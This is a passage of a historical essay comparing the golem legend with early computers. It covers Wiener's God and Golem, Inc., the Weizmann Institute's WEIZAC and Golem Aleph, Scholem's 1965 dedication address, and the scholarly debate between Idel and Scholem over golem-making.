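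Users who refuse responsibility and expect to blame the machine have less reason to examine its instructions. Wiener also holds users responsible for harm they could not have foreseen. This may seem harsh, particularly since he insists that learning machines surprise even their designers. He explains his view in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he describes a "sense of tragedy" that he thought Americans lacked. In a tragic world, punishment also falls on people whose only crime is ignorance. This is too severe as a rule for assigning guilt, but it works better as advice to someone deciding whether to start a machine, because that person can still decline.

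### Is Wiener's golem too literal?

Readers often remember Wiener's golem as a servant that obeys too literally. Plays on Ideas' *Of Gadgets and People* (2012), a blog essay, places Loew's golem in a long line of servants who follow every command to the letter, then says that Wiener relates "such stories" to gadget worship. The first is Aesop, whose master told him to do nothing more or less than he was told. When the master asked for the oil flask, Aesop brought it empty.

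Wiener's sentence about literal-minded magic refers to the three tales he has just retold, not to the golem, which he mentions some ten pages earlier in the joke about patrons. The usual Prague story doesn't fit the pattern, and not all of Wiener's own tales do.

| Tale | What the person asks for | What goes wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Monkey's Paw" | £200 | The money comes as compensation for the son's death | The last wish sends the ghost away |
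| "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" | Water for a tub | The boy forgets the words that stop the broom | The sorcerer returns and scolds him |
| "The Fisherman and the Jinni" | Nothing | The jinni has vowed to kill whoever frees him | The fisherman tricks him back into the jar |
| Loew's golem | Housework | Loew forgets to take out the paper for the Sabbath | Loew removes the paper |

Only the monkey's paw fully shows the fault Wiener describes, in which a wish is granted in a way that defeats the wisher's intention. The apprentice's broom does as it is told, but the boy cannot stop it. The jinni has plans of his own, and Loew's golem does not misread its orders.

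The summary has some basis in golem stories generally. In Yudl Rosenberg's 1909 book, the rabbi's wife tells the golem to fetch water and it floods the house, much like Goethe's broom. But on his last page Wiener compares the machine and the golem as products of creative activity, and he says nothing there about how either one follows orders. The title *God and Golem, Inc.* makes the mistake easier, because a reader who takes the machine to be the modern golem, and thinks of machines as literal-minded, could conclude that the golem is literal-minded too. Samuel Arbesman, a scientist who presents Wiener as an early writer on how to make artificial intelligence do what people intend, starts from the right story, "The Monkey's Paw."

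## Golem Aleph: the Weizmann Institute computer

The computer that Scholem compared with the golem stood in Rehovot, a farming town about twenty kilometres south of Tel Aviv. It succeeded WEIZAC, the first computer built at the Weizmann Institute. Chaim Pekeris, the head of the institute's applied mathematics department, led both projects.

### WEIZAC

Pekeris (1908–1993) was a Lithuanian-born mathematician who trained in the United States and began working with computers there in 1943. After the war he joined a weather project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where John von Neumann's group was designing a computer. He moved to Rehovot in 1948 and wanted a similar one there. Corry and Leviathan (2019) write in *WEIZAC*, a history based largely on the Weizmann Institute's archives, that the idea sounded foolish in a poor new country that rationed food, clothes and furniture.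 Albert Einstein, who sat on an advisory committee, asked why such a country needed a computer when Europe had hardly any, but von Neumann persuaded him. According to Bogdanowicz (2006), in *Middle East's First Computer Named History Milestone*, the Weizmann Institute set aside $50,000 for the computer, a fifth of its budget.

Gerald Estrin, an engineer from von Neumann's group, arrived in late 1953 with his wife Thelma, also an engineer. In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Remembering Israel's First Computer* (2004), he recalled finding no trained staff and no parts or tools in the country, not even a soldering iron. He kept close to the Princeton design to be sure of finishing. The main change was a memory of 4,096 words instead of 1,024, where a word is the fixed-length string of binary digits that a computer handles as one unit. On 20 March 1955 the team connected the power in front of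 invited guests, and a capacitor blew up in a shower of sparks. WEIZAC ran its first program that October, and Israeli newspapers called it an "electronic brain".

Pekeris used WEIZAC mainly for problems in physics and geophysics that nobody could have solved by hand. It spent hundreds of hours calculating the world's ocean tides. The Weizmann Institute reports that he and his colleagues used the results to predict the location of a point in the South Atlantic where the tide neither rises nor falls, and that later measurements confirmed the prediction. In 1958 Pekeris published the energy of a helium atom in its lowest state to about ten significant figures, a calculation that filled WEIZAC's memory. He and two colleagues also calculated how the whole Earth would vibrate after a large shock. In 1960, after the earthquakes in Chile, four laboratories detected such vibrations for the first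 time.

WEIZAC ran until 29 December 1963. Aviezri Fraenkel, one of its designers, says in the American Committee for the Weizmann Institute's *Advancing Technology* that it was very reliable but its components slowly broke down.

### From 13 decimal places to 19

Pekeris and Zvi Riesel, who had taken over from Estrin as chief engineer, started thinking about a successor about two years after WEIZAC came into use. Smil Ruhman, who joined the institute in 1961, became chief engineer of the new project. As a student in Philadelphia he had documented the design of EDVAC, one of the earliest computers to keep its program in memory, and he thought there was no better way to learn computer design.

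Ruhman's team also started from an American machine. In a report on the new computer's first day of use, JTA calls the model the "Illinois Computer" and gives its accuracy as 13 decimal places. This was probably ILLIAC II, which the University of Illinois began designing in 1958 and brought into use in 1962. Hackaday's *ILLIAC Was HAL 9000's Granddaddy* (2018) describes ILLIAC II as a transistor machine with words of 52 binary digits, or bits, which fits JTA's figure well. Thirteen decimal digits take about 43 bits, leaving nine for the sign and for the exponent that fixes the position of the decimal point.

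According to JTA, the new computer was as fast as the Illinois machine but worked to 19 decimal places. WEIZAC's numbers had 12 digits. The Weizmann Institute gives the new machine's word length as 75 bits, which is consistent with JTA's figure, since 19 decimal digits need about 63 bits. The institute also claims that no other computer of the time could handle words as long. That may be true of 1964, although the Harvard Mark I, a much slower machine of the 1940s, worked with 23 decimal digits.

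Ruhman used printed circuits, which are Wiener's example of an operative image, and a new type of switching transistor. These choices supposedly made the computer ten times as powerful as its model, which is hard to reconcile with JTA's report that the two ran at the same speed.

The extra digits matter because a computer rounds its results, and subtracting two nearly equal numbers can make the rounding error large relative to the answer. For example, 1.234567890123 and 1.234567890000 each have 13 digits, but their difference, 0.000000000123, has only three significant ones. With 19 digits in each number, the difference would have nine. A tidal calculation involves a very large number of these operations, each using the results of earlier ones, so small errors can grow until they are larger than the answer itself.

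JTA gives the cost of construction as $800,000, sixteen times WEIZAC's original allocation. It adds that the institute had bought an American computer the year before for $1,100,000. Corry and Leviathan identify this stopgap as a CDC 1604, made by the Control Data Corporation, and say it was donated. Both accounts could be right if a donor paid for it. In 1962 the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar wrote a memorandum supporting the institute's application for a high-speed computer, calling its record with WEIZAC "unequalled in the world".

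### What Golem Aleph could and could not do

JTA reported that the new computer could plot ocean tides and currents, which the American one could not. WEIZAC had already mapped tides using shorter numbers, so the claim was probably about accuracy. The CDC 1604 normally worked to ten or eleven digits. Programmers could get more by spreading one number over two words, but this made the calculation much slower.

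The computer's best-known users were molecular scientists. Ada Yonath, who later won a Nobel Prize for her work on the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, started her doctorate at the institute in 1965. She and her supervisor, Wolfie Traub, used the Golem and the CDC 1604 to work out the structure of collagen, the protein in skin and tendons. A program generated possible helical structures, and they kept those that matched collagen's X-ray diffraction patterns. At the end of the 1960s Arieh Warshel and Michael Levitt wrote a program that calculated the energy of a molecule in a given shape and the forces on its atoms. They shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work that grew out of this program. Corry and Leviathan write that few other places in the world could have given them the computing power they needed.

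In 1963 Fraenkel, an observant Jew, launched the Responsa Project at the institute, which dealt with words instead of measurements. It let people search the full text of rabbis' written answers to questions of Jewish law, while most computerised searches of the time relied on indexes.

Pekeris said the new computer could not forecast the next day's weather. He told JTA that the institute intended to build a "Super Golem" for such problems. American meteorologists had been producing routine forecasts by computer since 1955, so he presumably meant a more detailed or more accurate forecast.

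Nothing in these accounts suggests that Golem Aleph ran a program that improved with practice, as Samuel's checkers program did, although Scholem said at the dedication that the computer seemed able, in some ways, to learn. It could have run such a program, since Samuel's ran on an ordinary IBM computer, but learning would have been a feature of the program, not the machine. In the uses that Corry and Leviathan describe, scientists decided what to calculate and wrote out the steps, and the computer carried them out.

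In January 1957 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, wrote to Amos de Shalit, a physicist at the institute, about a conversation he could not forget. He asked whether de Shalit could imagine a machine writing the Book of Job, Plato's *Symposium* or Einstein's theory of relativity. He thought that the most sophisticated machine would perhaps "be able to fulfill its builder's will" but could do no more, whereas the human mind had almost no limits. Samuel's losses to his own checkers program are a partial answer, but they don't settle Ben-Gurion's question about works of genius.

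### The later Golems

Corry and Leviathan write that as soon as the Golem was running, the institute built an identical machine for much less, because component prices had fallen dramatically. The institute also began designing a separate computer, GOLEM B, which was probably Pekeris's "Super Golem". The project ran into unexpected difficulties, and although the engineers completed the design by 1974, the machine was fully working only in 1976. By then the institute had a computing centre with IBM equipment, and it built no more computers. Fraenkel recalls that there had once been talk of building computers commercially.

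The institute's account dates "GOLEM II" to 1972. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's first computer to be celebrated in Rehovot* (2006) gives the same year, but in nearly the same words, so it isn't independent evidence. Corry and Leviathan are more reliable on the separate GOLEM B, because they cite a 1983 institute press release. The 1972 date may refer to an earlier stage, or to the identical machine, which people have also called the second Golem.

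### How the computer got its name

WEIZAC was short for Weizmann Automatic Computer, and Pekeris made the name official in 1956 because the department was already using it. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, when Scholem heard that the next computer was complete, he suggested that Pekeris call it Golem Aleph. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain why. The story comes from Scholem, who told it at the ceremony.

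The National Library of Israel's *WEIZAC and GOLEM* mentions Scholem and the novelist S. Y. Agnon among the intellectuals Pekeris knew outside science. Pekeris liked to mix Jewish tradition with computing. At a conference in 1964 he adapted the prophet Micah's vision of peace, hoping that every man would sit under his vine and his fig tree and enjoy "his private electronic computer".

The library says only that the naming followed the computer's completion, which it dates to 1963. Its other article has firmer evidence in a headline from the newspaper *Maariv* of 30 December 1963, the day after WEIZAC stopped running, about preparations in Rehovot for the presentation of "Golem B". If Scholem was the first to propose the name, he must have done so by then, almost eighteen months before he explained it in public. The library also reproduces a clipping from *The Sentinel*, a Jewish weekly in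 Chicago, dated 22 April 1965, eight weeks before the dedication but too late to help establish the name's origin.

The "B" in the headline is odd, because design of the computer later called GOLEM B had not yet begun. Someone may have counted WEIZAC as the first golem and the new machine as the second, or the newspaper may have got the letter wrong. Either way, the headline is evidence that the name "Golem" was in use in 1963, but not "Aleph", which Pekeris and Scholem may have chosen later.

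### When the computer was finished

Published dates for the new computer's completion differ. The National Library gives 1963, the Weizmann Institute and Bogdanowicz give 1964, and Corry and Leviathan say that the institute activated it in 1965.

The sources disagree partly because they choose different events. The Weizmann Institute's *The Weizac Days* says that the Estrins returned to Israel briefly in 1963, when WEIZAC was retiring and the Golem "was about to be launched". Corry and Leviathan print a photograph, dated 1964, of Gerald Estrin with Pekeris and two colleagues beside the Golem. If he made only one visit, it was probably around New Year 1964, which would also fit the *Maariv* headline about a coming presentation. By then the institute had something to show, though it still needed the CDC 1604 for its calculations.

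JTA reported that the computer had gone into use that day, but the report is undated. The only clue to its date is its mention of an American computer bought "last year". The CDC 1604 arrived towards the end of 1963, so the report is probably from 1964, unless the institute completed the purchase after delivery. However, Corry and Leviathan cite the institute's scientific activity report for 1965, and they are the only ones here who worked through the institute's internal records.

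The engineers most likely had the computer ready to show around the beginning of 1964, began using it during that year, and had it in full service in 1965. WEIZAC had also come into service in stages. It ran its first program in October 1955, received its main memory in September 1956 and, according to *The Weizac Days*, went into full operation only in early 1958. When Scholem dedicated Golem Aleph on 17 June 1965, the computer had probably existed for about a year and a half.

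## Scholem's address of 17 June 1965

Scholem spoke at the dedication of Golem Aleph because Pekeris had made the speech a condition of accepting the name. He began, "Once upon a time there was a great rabbi in Prague." He retold the legend, explained what he thought it meant, and then compared the golem with the new computer one feature at a time. Much of this was comic, but Scholem had been working on the golem since 1933, and several of the jokes draw on points he had argued in his scholarship.

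*Commentary*, an American Jewish monthly, printed the address in January 1966 as "The Golem of Prague and the Golem of Rehovoth". A German version, *Der Golem von Prag und der Golem von Rehovot*, appeared in 1970 in the second volume of Scholem's *Judaica* essays, and he reprinted the English one in *The Messianic Idea in Judaism* (1971). The English text is presumably not a translation, since it came out four years before the German. The reprints may have confused some readers about the date of the address. The intellectual historian Mark Lilla quotes its opening line in *Ignorance and Bliss* but dates it to 1969.

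### The story Scholem told

In Scholem's version, as Lilla retells it, Rabbi Loew gave the clay figure the power of his own mind, a power that came ultimately from God. He did this by putting a slip of paper with the divine name into its mouth. The rest is the familiar tale of the forgotten Sabbath, except that this golem grew into a giant as it raged through the ghetto.

This is close to the version that Leopold Weisel published in 1847, which appears in translation in Sefaria's anthology *The Golem*. Weisel's golem is a cheap servant that doesn't eat or drink, needs no wages, and doesn't answer when its master scolds it. When it runs wild, it tears down houses and uproots trees, but it doesn't grow. Weisel also adds the legal difficulty that Jews may neither create nor destroy on the Sabbath. The rabbi can stop the golem only because the Altneuschul, whose timetable the rest of Prague follows,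 has not yet begun the Sabbath prayers.

Scholem's giant therefore combines the Prague legend with the tale of Elijah of Chełm, whose golem grew. He knew this, since he had argued that the Prague story came from the Chełm one. In the version Jakob Grimm published, a man lets his golem grow so tall that he can't reach its forehead. He orders it to take off his boots and rubs out the letter there when it bends down, and the falling clay crushes him. Scholem's main story ends more happily, which suited the occasion.

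The National Library of Israel's account of the computer follows the address closely, but the library also describes the golem as protecting the Jews from antisemitic attacks. That role is a late addition, and the Jewish Virtual Library calls the golem's link with ritual murder accusations "entirely a modern literary invention".

### A replica of Adam

Scholem called the making of a golem "an affirmation of the productive and creative power of Man", according to the Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, an extract from a book by Michael Rosen. Drawing on Genesis, he argued that Adam was a golem, made out of earth, until God gave him a spark of divine intelligence and creative power. Scholem described the golem of legend as a replica of Adam, and found it unsurprising that man, having been created this way, would try to repeat the act on a small scale.

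The Talmud's timetable of Adam's first day supports the comparison. God gathers Adam's dust in the first hour and shapes it into a golem in the second. Adam receives a soul in the fourth hour, sins in the tenth, and has to leave Eden in the twelfth. So the first golem escaped his maker's control within a day, after receiving a soul, which the golem of Prague never had.

The sources agree less on whether people should use the power. In a commentary on *Sefer Yetzirah* from around 1100, Judah ben Barzillai tells how Abraham studied the book alone and understood nothing, until a heavenly voice asked whether he was trying to set himself up as God's equal and told him to find a companion. Abraham and Shem, the son of Noah, then studied it together for three years until they knew how to create a world. In the story of Jeremiah and Ben Sira, whose golem warns them that people will abandon God for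 the makers, Jeremiah draws the stricter lesson that one should study these matters to learn the Creator's power but never practise them. Scholem praised human creativity in his address, but he also mentioned this text, and remarked that Nietzsche's cry "God is dead" had first appeared in a kabbalistic warning against making a golem.

The objection concerns pride and idolatry, not giants in the street, so it would apply even to a computer that worked perfectly. Scholem did not try to answer it at Rehovot.

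### Rabbi Loew's descendants

Scholem then recalled how proud the aeronautical engineer Theodore von Kármán was to count Rabbi Loew among his ancestors. He added two spiritual descendants of the rabbi, von Neumann and Wiener, whom he described as the chief contributors to "the magic that has produced the modern Golem." Both were Jewish by birth. Von Neumann had died in 1957, and Wiener a little over a year before the address.

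The compliment suits von Neumann better than Wiener. The computer von Neumann's group built at Princeton was the model for WEIZAC, and he had persuaded Einstein that Israel should have a computer. Wiener's part in building computers was small. In 1940 he sent Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, a proposal for an electronic calculating machine that would use binary numbers, but nothing came of it. He was influential for his account of what such machines had in common with living things. Scholem also left out people with a stronger claim than Wiener's, such as Alan Turing and the engineers who designed EDVAC.

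Scholem claimed that a straight line linked the kabbalists' golem to the engineers' one. Wiener had denied this in 1948, when he put the magical automaton off the main line that led to the modern machine. Wiener's view is better history, because nobody has shown that an engineer learned anything from a golem text. Scholem's claim makes more sense as one about a shared idea, that a person who knows the right signs and the right order can make something that acts. His comparisons test how much of that idea the two golems share.

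| Feature | The golem of Prague | Golem Aleph |
|---|---|---|
| Basic signs | The 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet | 0 and 1 |
| What makes it work | The divine name | Electricity |
| Shape | Human | Nothing like a human being |
| Size | Grows in its rage | Likely to shrink |
| Mistakes | Probably cannot correct them | Seems able, in some ways, to learn |

### Twenty-two letters and two digits

*Sefer Yetzirah* teaches that God engraved, weighed, exchanged and combined the letters and used them to form the soul of everything that exists or ever will. A computer has only two signs, and Scholem pointed out that everything it handles can be translated into them. He called this progress and said, "I daresay the old Kabbalists would have been glad to learn of this simplification."

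The translation really is easy. Five binary digits can stand for 32 different things, which is more than enough for the Hebrew alphabet. It would even cover the ten numbers that *Sefer Yetzirah* adds to the letters, with nothing left over. To take an example that is not Scholem's, number the letters from 1 to 22 and let 00000 stand for a blank. The word *emet*, "truth", consists of alef, mem and tav, the 1st, 13th and 22nd letters:

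- *emet*: 00001 01101 10110
- *met*: 00000 01101 10110

In this code, changing a single 1 to a 0 turns "truth" into "dead", the same change the rabbi makes when he rubs out the first letter on the golem's forehead. One 75-digit word in Golem Aleph could hold fifteen Hebrew letters.

The kabbalists and the engineers also share an interest in combinations. The 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet make 231 different pairs, which the golem-makers called gates. Eleazar of Worms, a leader of the Rhineland pietists who died around 1238, gives the number as 221 in the text Sefaria translates. In a strictly ordered procedure that a programmer would recognise, he tells the maker to go through the gates limb by limb, using the letter that corresponds to each limb.

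For Eleazar, the letters were connected with the things they made. *Sefer Yetzirah* links particular letters to fire, air and water, to the planets and to parts of the body, and he held that this link let each letter act on a limb. The binary digit 1 has no such connection with anything. It stands for part of a letter, a tide or a temperature only because a programmer decided that it should. In *The Name of God and the Linguistic Theory of the Kabbala*, Scholem explains that every mystical theory of language starts from the conviction that language has an inner side beyond what it communicates. A code keeps only what people can communicate, so the kabbalists would probably not have been glad of the "simplification", which throws away what they cared about most.

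Scholem must have expected at least some of his audience to see the joke. Leibniz had made a similar comparison seriously. He worked out binary arithmetic in the seventeenth century and saw in it an image of the creation, with 1 for God and 0 for the nothing from which God made the world. The serious part of Scholem's remark has held up very well. The Responsa Project at the Weizmann Institute was already encoding rabbinic texts in binary, and since 1965 engineers have done the same with speech, pictures, music and whole libraries.

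### The name and the electric current

Scholem said that both golems run on energy. The rabbi's golem has the power of the divine name, and the computer has electricity.

The comparison of the divine name to electricity is the weakest, because it treats supplying power and giving instructions as the same job. Electricity powers a computer, but the program tells it what to do. The divine name does both for the golem, and its form matters, as a program's does. In Kohn's footnote of 1834, the golem has one name for weekdays and another for the Sabbath, and it goes wild because it has the wrong text in its mouth, much as a computer misbehaves when it has the wrong program.

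Scholem would have done better to compare the name with the program. The slip of paper is a written text that somebody can put into the golem, take out and replace, and in 1965 programmers often fed their programs into a machine on paper tape or cards. The resemblance ends when the rabbi removes the paper, because the paper supposedly has power of its own. A program has none, and nothing else in a computer is equivalent to the power of the name.

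### Beauty, size and learning

Scholem conceded that the computer didn't look like a man. "External beauty has been denied to him," he said, and he hoped to find out in due time what spiritual beauties lurked inside. He was joking that the comparison failed here, but it holds better than he suggested, because not all golem stories require a human shape or a body of clay. The Talmud mentions a created calf alongside the man Rava made. The seventeenth-century scholar Delmedigo recorded a story in which Solomon ibn Gabirol, an eleventh-century poet and philosopher in Spain, made a woman to wait on him. She was closer to a machine than anything in the Prague legend. When somebody denounced ibn Gabirol to the authorities, he proved that she was not a complete creature by taking her apart into pieces of wood and hinges.

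Scholem noted that the golem of Prague grew larger when it flew into its rage, whereas engineers expected computers to get smaller. Two months earlier the chemist Gordon Moore, who directed research at the electronics company Fairchild, had predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. Computers did shrink, and a telephone can now do far more than a machine that once filled a hall.

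However, the prediction covers only the size of the parts. JTA's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed* reports that the institute was already planning a more capable machine, the "Super Golem", and operators have since filled buildings with small, fast components. The contrast with the legend is also more comforting than it should be. The giant golem is dangerous because nobody is strong enough to hold it or tall enough to reach its forehead, but a computer's power has never depended on its bulk, and engineers made the parts smaller largely to make the machines more powerful.

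Scholem doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes. The new golem seemed "able, in some ways, to learn and to improve himself", and he congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on doing better than the ancient ones. He conflated correcting mistakes with learning. Any scientific computer of 1965 could correct itself within a calculation. To find the square root of 2, for instance, a program can start with a guess of 1, divide 2 by the guess, and average the guess and the result. That gives 1.5. Repeating the step gives 1.4167 and then 1.4142, which is right to four decimal places. Each round reduces the error, but the next time the program runs, it starts again from 1 and does no better. A program that learns does better the next time, as Samuel's checkers program did.

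Golem Aleph could certainly do the first, but no account shows it doing the second, so Scholem's "in some ways" was a sensible hedge in 1965. Programs that improve with practice have since become common, so the comparison is more accurate now than when he made it.

This is also true of the golem. The golem of the servant tales never gets better at fetching water. The only golem who corrects a mistake is the man whom Jeremiah and Ben Sira made, and he corrects his makers' mistake rather than his own.

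Scholem welcomed the computer's ability to learn, while Wiener was concerned that a learning machine may act in ways its designer did not foresee. Scholem also contrasted the golem, which grows in size, with the computer, which shrinks. But a learning computer grows in ability, so the legend's motif of growth best fits the capacity for learning on which Scholem congratulated the computer's makers.

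### Speech, thought and love

The golem of Prague could not speak, and neither, in any real sense, could Golem Aleph. A prayer-book commentary of 1560, in another selection on Sefaria, explains that scripture mentions speech together with intelligence because a man can make a new creature with *Sefer Yetzirah* but only God can give it speech. In his address, Scholem also links speech with reason and intuition, and treats it as what a human maker cannot supply.

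Scholem noted in his encyclopaedia article that some sources allow the golem to talk, as the one in the Ben Sira story does. The majority view is that a golem cannot speak, but the tradition never settled the matter.

Computers began to change soon after Scholem compared them with the golem. In January 1966, the month in which *Commentary* printed the address, Joseph Weizenbaum published his description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. ELIZA did not understand what people typed, but some of them felt that it did. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and people were soon using it to write wedding toasts, obituaries and term papers, according to the Washington Examiner.

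Rabbi Zera found out that Rava's man was artificial by talking to him and getting no answer, a test that no longer works on computers. One can conclude that the commentator of 1560 was wrong and that people can give speech to what they make. Or one can say, with the kabbalists Scholem studied, that speech is more than producing the right sentences. The second answer saves the doctrine, and it has substance because Scholem thought that mystical theories of language had begun from this conviction long before machines could produce sentences.

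Independent thought is harder to test than speech, because nobody can talk with a golem to learn what it is thinking. The golem of legend understands orders but has no will of its own. Golem Aleph also followed instructions, and in 1965 Samuel would have said the same of every computer. In the argument over Samuel's program, the answer depends on what one means by independence. Learning programs had it by 1959 if it means doing what the maker didn't foresee, but a program with a fixed goal lacks it, however surprising its moves, if it means having aims that no one else supplied.

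Love is almost absent from the golem legend. According to the arts section of the Jewish Virtual Library article, questions such as the golem's love for a woman had no place in the popular tales and came in with modern writers. Where desire appears in an older text, it is human desire. Isaiah Horowitz, a rabbi of the early seventeenth century, suggested that Joseph's brothers had used *Sefer Yetzirah* to make female creatures and kept company with them, and that Joseph mistook the creatures for real women and reported his brothers to their father for immorality. Nobody in the story asks what the creatures felt. A computer without love is therefore like the golem of the old legends in this respect, and the question of whether either could love is a modern one.

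### Outgrowing control, and the plea at the end

Scholem raised the danger before the end of his address, while explaining the idea of the golem. He described a creature that people make by intelligence and concentration and that performs tasks under its creator's control, but that may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control and develop destructive potentialities." In the same passage he called it a replica of Adam. The tendency to get out of hand is therefore part of what a golem is, and human beings have it too.

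He said much less about how a computer would come to do this. In the tale the cause is a forgotten slip of paper. In the Chełm legend, as he understood it, the cause is the strength of the earth from which the golem is made, which a computer lacks. Wiener had proposed actual causes, such as a badly stated goal, a process too fast for people to follow, or habits that a machine picks up in learning. Scholem's warning is more general than Wiener's and gives an engineer less to work with, but it does not depend on any one type of machine.

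Scholem ended the address with a mock complaint. He said he had long wanted the Weizmann Institute to set up an "Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic", but it had preferred applied mathematics, with its "sinister possibilities", to his more direct magical approach. The institute, he said, did not know what it was letting itself in for when it chose Pekeris over him. He resigned himself to this and told the golem and its creator, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world." His last word was "Shalom", which means both peace and goodbye.

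The joke reverses the usual ranking of science and magic. Many of Scholem's predecessors had dismissed Kabbalah as superstition, and a scientist might have been expected to find demons more sinister than equations. But twenty years after Hiroshima, as everyone in the audience knew, mathematicians had the means to destroy the world. The phrase "destroy the world" also comes from the golem tradition, in which Elijah of Chełm unmade his golem because he feared that it would destroy the universe.

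Scholem addressed his plea to both the golem and its creator, although the National Library of Israel describes it only as a request to the inventors. Telling the golem to behave is funny because a computer can't hear, yet in the legend people do give golems orders. Telling the creator is serious because in 1965 Pekeris and his colleagues decided what Golem Aleph calculated. But the plea included no equivalent of pulling out the slip of paper to stop the golem, and Scholem didn't say who should stop the computer or when.

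### Where "The Idea of the Golem" puts the danger

Scholem's main scholarly treatment of the golem, "The Idea of the Golem", began as a German lecture in 1953 at Eranos, an annual meeting of scholars of religion and psychology in Switzerland, whose theme that year was man and the earth. The English translation appeared in *On the Kabbalah and Its Symbolism* in 1965, the year he spoke at Rehovot. About twenty years after the Eranos lecture, his student Yosef Ben-Shlomo prepared a Hebrew version under his supervision, with many more sources and some small corrections.

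The occasion probably helped shape the argument, which gives earth a large role. In one rabbinic text Adam, while still a golem, stretches from one end of the world to the other. In another he sees all the generations to come, though he has no soul yet. Scholem concluded that the golem must have some hidden power from the earth, and he used this idea to explain why later golems grow and turn violent.

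In the essay's discussion of the medieval ritual, Scholem held that making a golem, like any great act of creation, endangered the creator through the strain of the process, not through anything the golem might do. The evidence is in texts such as one by Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century Spanish kabbalist. In his account, each letter governs a limb, in the reciter's body as well as the golem's. If the reciter mispronounces a letter, the limb it governs leaves its place in his body and changes its nature, injuring him but not the golem.

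The danger comes from the golem itself only in the later popular tales, where the golem also becomes a useful servant. In the encyclopaedia article, Scholem describes a new motif in these tales, the "unrestrained power of the elements", which can bring havoc. He found it first in the stories about Elijah of Chełm.

At Rehovot Scholem drew almost entirely on the later tradition, which suited a machine that had work to do. His closing words return to the creator, but in a new position. Abulafia's reciter risks his own limbs if he makes an error, whereas Pekeris risked only a wrong answer from an error in a program, and Scholem was asking him to think about everyone else.

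### Idel's criticism

Moshe Idel, whose book *Golem* (1990) is the fullest study of the subject since Scholem's, begins by acknowledging a large debt to him. Idel's complaint is partly that Scholem spoke about the concept of the golem in general because the Eranos audience could not have followed a close study of Hebrew manuscripts. He suspects that later writers took over the limits of that lecture along with its findings. Idel instead finds many recipes and many opinions. In his addition to Scholem's encyclopaedia article, he lists kabbalists who explained the golem by the magic of the stars, others who treated it as a figure to visualise in different colours, and others who made it a symbol of the divine world.

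Scholem and Idel disagree about how old the techniques for making a golem are. Scholem tended to regard the magical use of *Sefer Yetzirah* as a late interpretation, and he traced both the instructions and the new meaning of the word "golem" to Eleazar of Worms, in the early thirteenth century. Idel argues that the techniques probably developed much earlier, because medieval writers had such varied traditions. He also points to Arabic descriptions of artificial men that predate the Rhineland circles and that some Jewish authors could have read. Scholem himself wavered, writing in a comment on Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator on the Talmud, that the idea of making a man with the divine name was already widespread in ordinary rabbinic tradition.

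The variety of methods is reasonable evidence of their age but doesn't prove it. *Sefer Yetzirah* supplies the letters but no instructions for making a golem, so several groups could have devised different methods within a generation or two. The case for an early date is stronger where Idel can cite an older text, as he does with the Arabic ones, although these aren't evidence that Jews were practising the technique.

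The dispute most relevant to the address is between Scholem and Idel over the purpose of making a golem. Scholem thought the ritual served the maker's inner experience. "The golem, no sooner created, is dissolved again into dust," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*, and the ritual's purpose was "purely psychic". He drew on Judah ben Barzillai's report that when the sages wanted to eat the calf they had made, they forgot everything they had learned. According to Apocryphal Pilgrim (2025), a blog on Jewish and early Christian texts, Idel replied that golem-making had a practical, experimental purpose. Idel prefers the term "technique" to Scholem's "ritual". He also notes that in another essay Scholem described the aim of the rite as breathing life into the golem, which sounds more like magic than symbolism.

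Eleazar's instructions can support either man because they are both a ceremony and a recipe. The maker purifies himself, puts on white clothes, works with two or three others, and uses "living water" to knead soil from a mountain where no one has ploughed. The historian David Shyovitz, whom Sefaria quotes, reads the procedure as a way of producing a body that is a small copy of the world, and not merely as a means to a mystical experience. The Jewish Museum Berlin takes a position between the two. In its catalogue, the museum accepts that the pietists actually used their tables, but says the golem had no practical function and only demonstrated the power to create.

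Part of the disagreement comes from the word "practical". Someone can carry out a procedure and expect it to work without wanting the golem to do chores. Idel is right that the texts describe people who expected something to happen to the clay. Scholem himself reports in his article that Elijah of Vilna, the leading Talmudist of the eighteenth century, told a pupil that he had started to make a golem as a boy and stopped because of a vision. That is hard to describe as the symbolic conclusion to a course of study. But none of the early sources gives the golem a job, as Scholem says.

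If, as Scholem's scholarship holds, the old kabbalists wanted only an experience, then the "modern Kabbalists" of his Rehovot speech were not more successful, because the two groups were attempting different things. The computer's direct link would then be with the folk tales, not the mystics. If Idel is correct, the mystics were experimenting to get a technique right, and Scholem's joke about Pekeris and his engineers is closer to the truth than his scholarship allows.

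## How later writers have used the two texts

The first readers of *God and Golem, Inc.* paid little attention to the golem. Crichton reviewed the book in the spring of 1964, soon after Wiener's death. He praised its treatment of learning machines, self-reproduction, fail-safe programs and ethics, but mentioned the golem only when he gave the title. He found the book "both fascinating and frustrating", partly because Wiener wrote for general readers but made points that only people with advanced mathematics could follow. The book won the National Book Award in Science, Philosophy and Religion in 1965. Crichton later wrote and directed *Westworld* (1973), about murderous robots in an amusement park, and Vudka lists it among films whose machines turn on people as the golem does. There is no evidence that Crichton got the idea from Wiener.

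### Azriel Rosenfeld and the prayer quorum

*Religion and the Robot* (Rosenfeld, 1966), an essay on golems and computers, appeared in the Orthodox Jewish journal *Tradition* in the autumn, some months after *Commentary* printed Scholem's address. Rosenfeld was both an ordained rabbi and a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. He cites neither Scholem nor Wiener, but he mentions Čapek's robots and the British mathematician Alan Turing. He comes closest to Wiener when he says that communist countries call computer science "Cybernetics," a name coined in America. He suspects that some researchers in those countries want to compete with God.

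Wiener and Scholem were concerned with what machines might do to people, while Rosenfeld asked what people would owe to a machine. He used "robot" to mean a computer that passes Turing's test, so that someone conversing with it by teletype cannot tell it from a human being, however long and cleverly he tries. Such a machine might demand civil rights, claim an immortal soul, or ask to convert to Judaism, which raises the question of whether Jewish law would count it as human.

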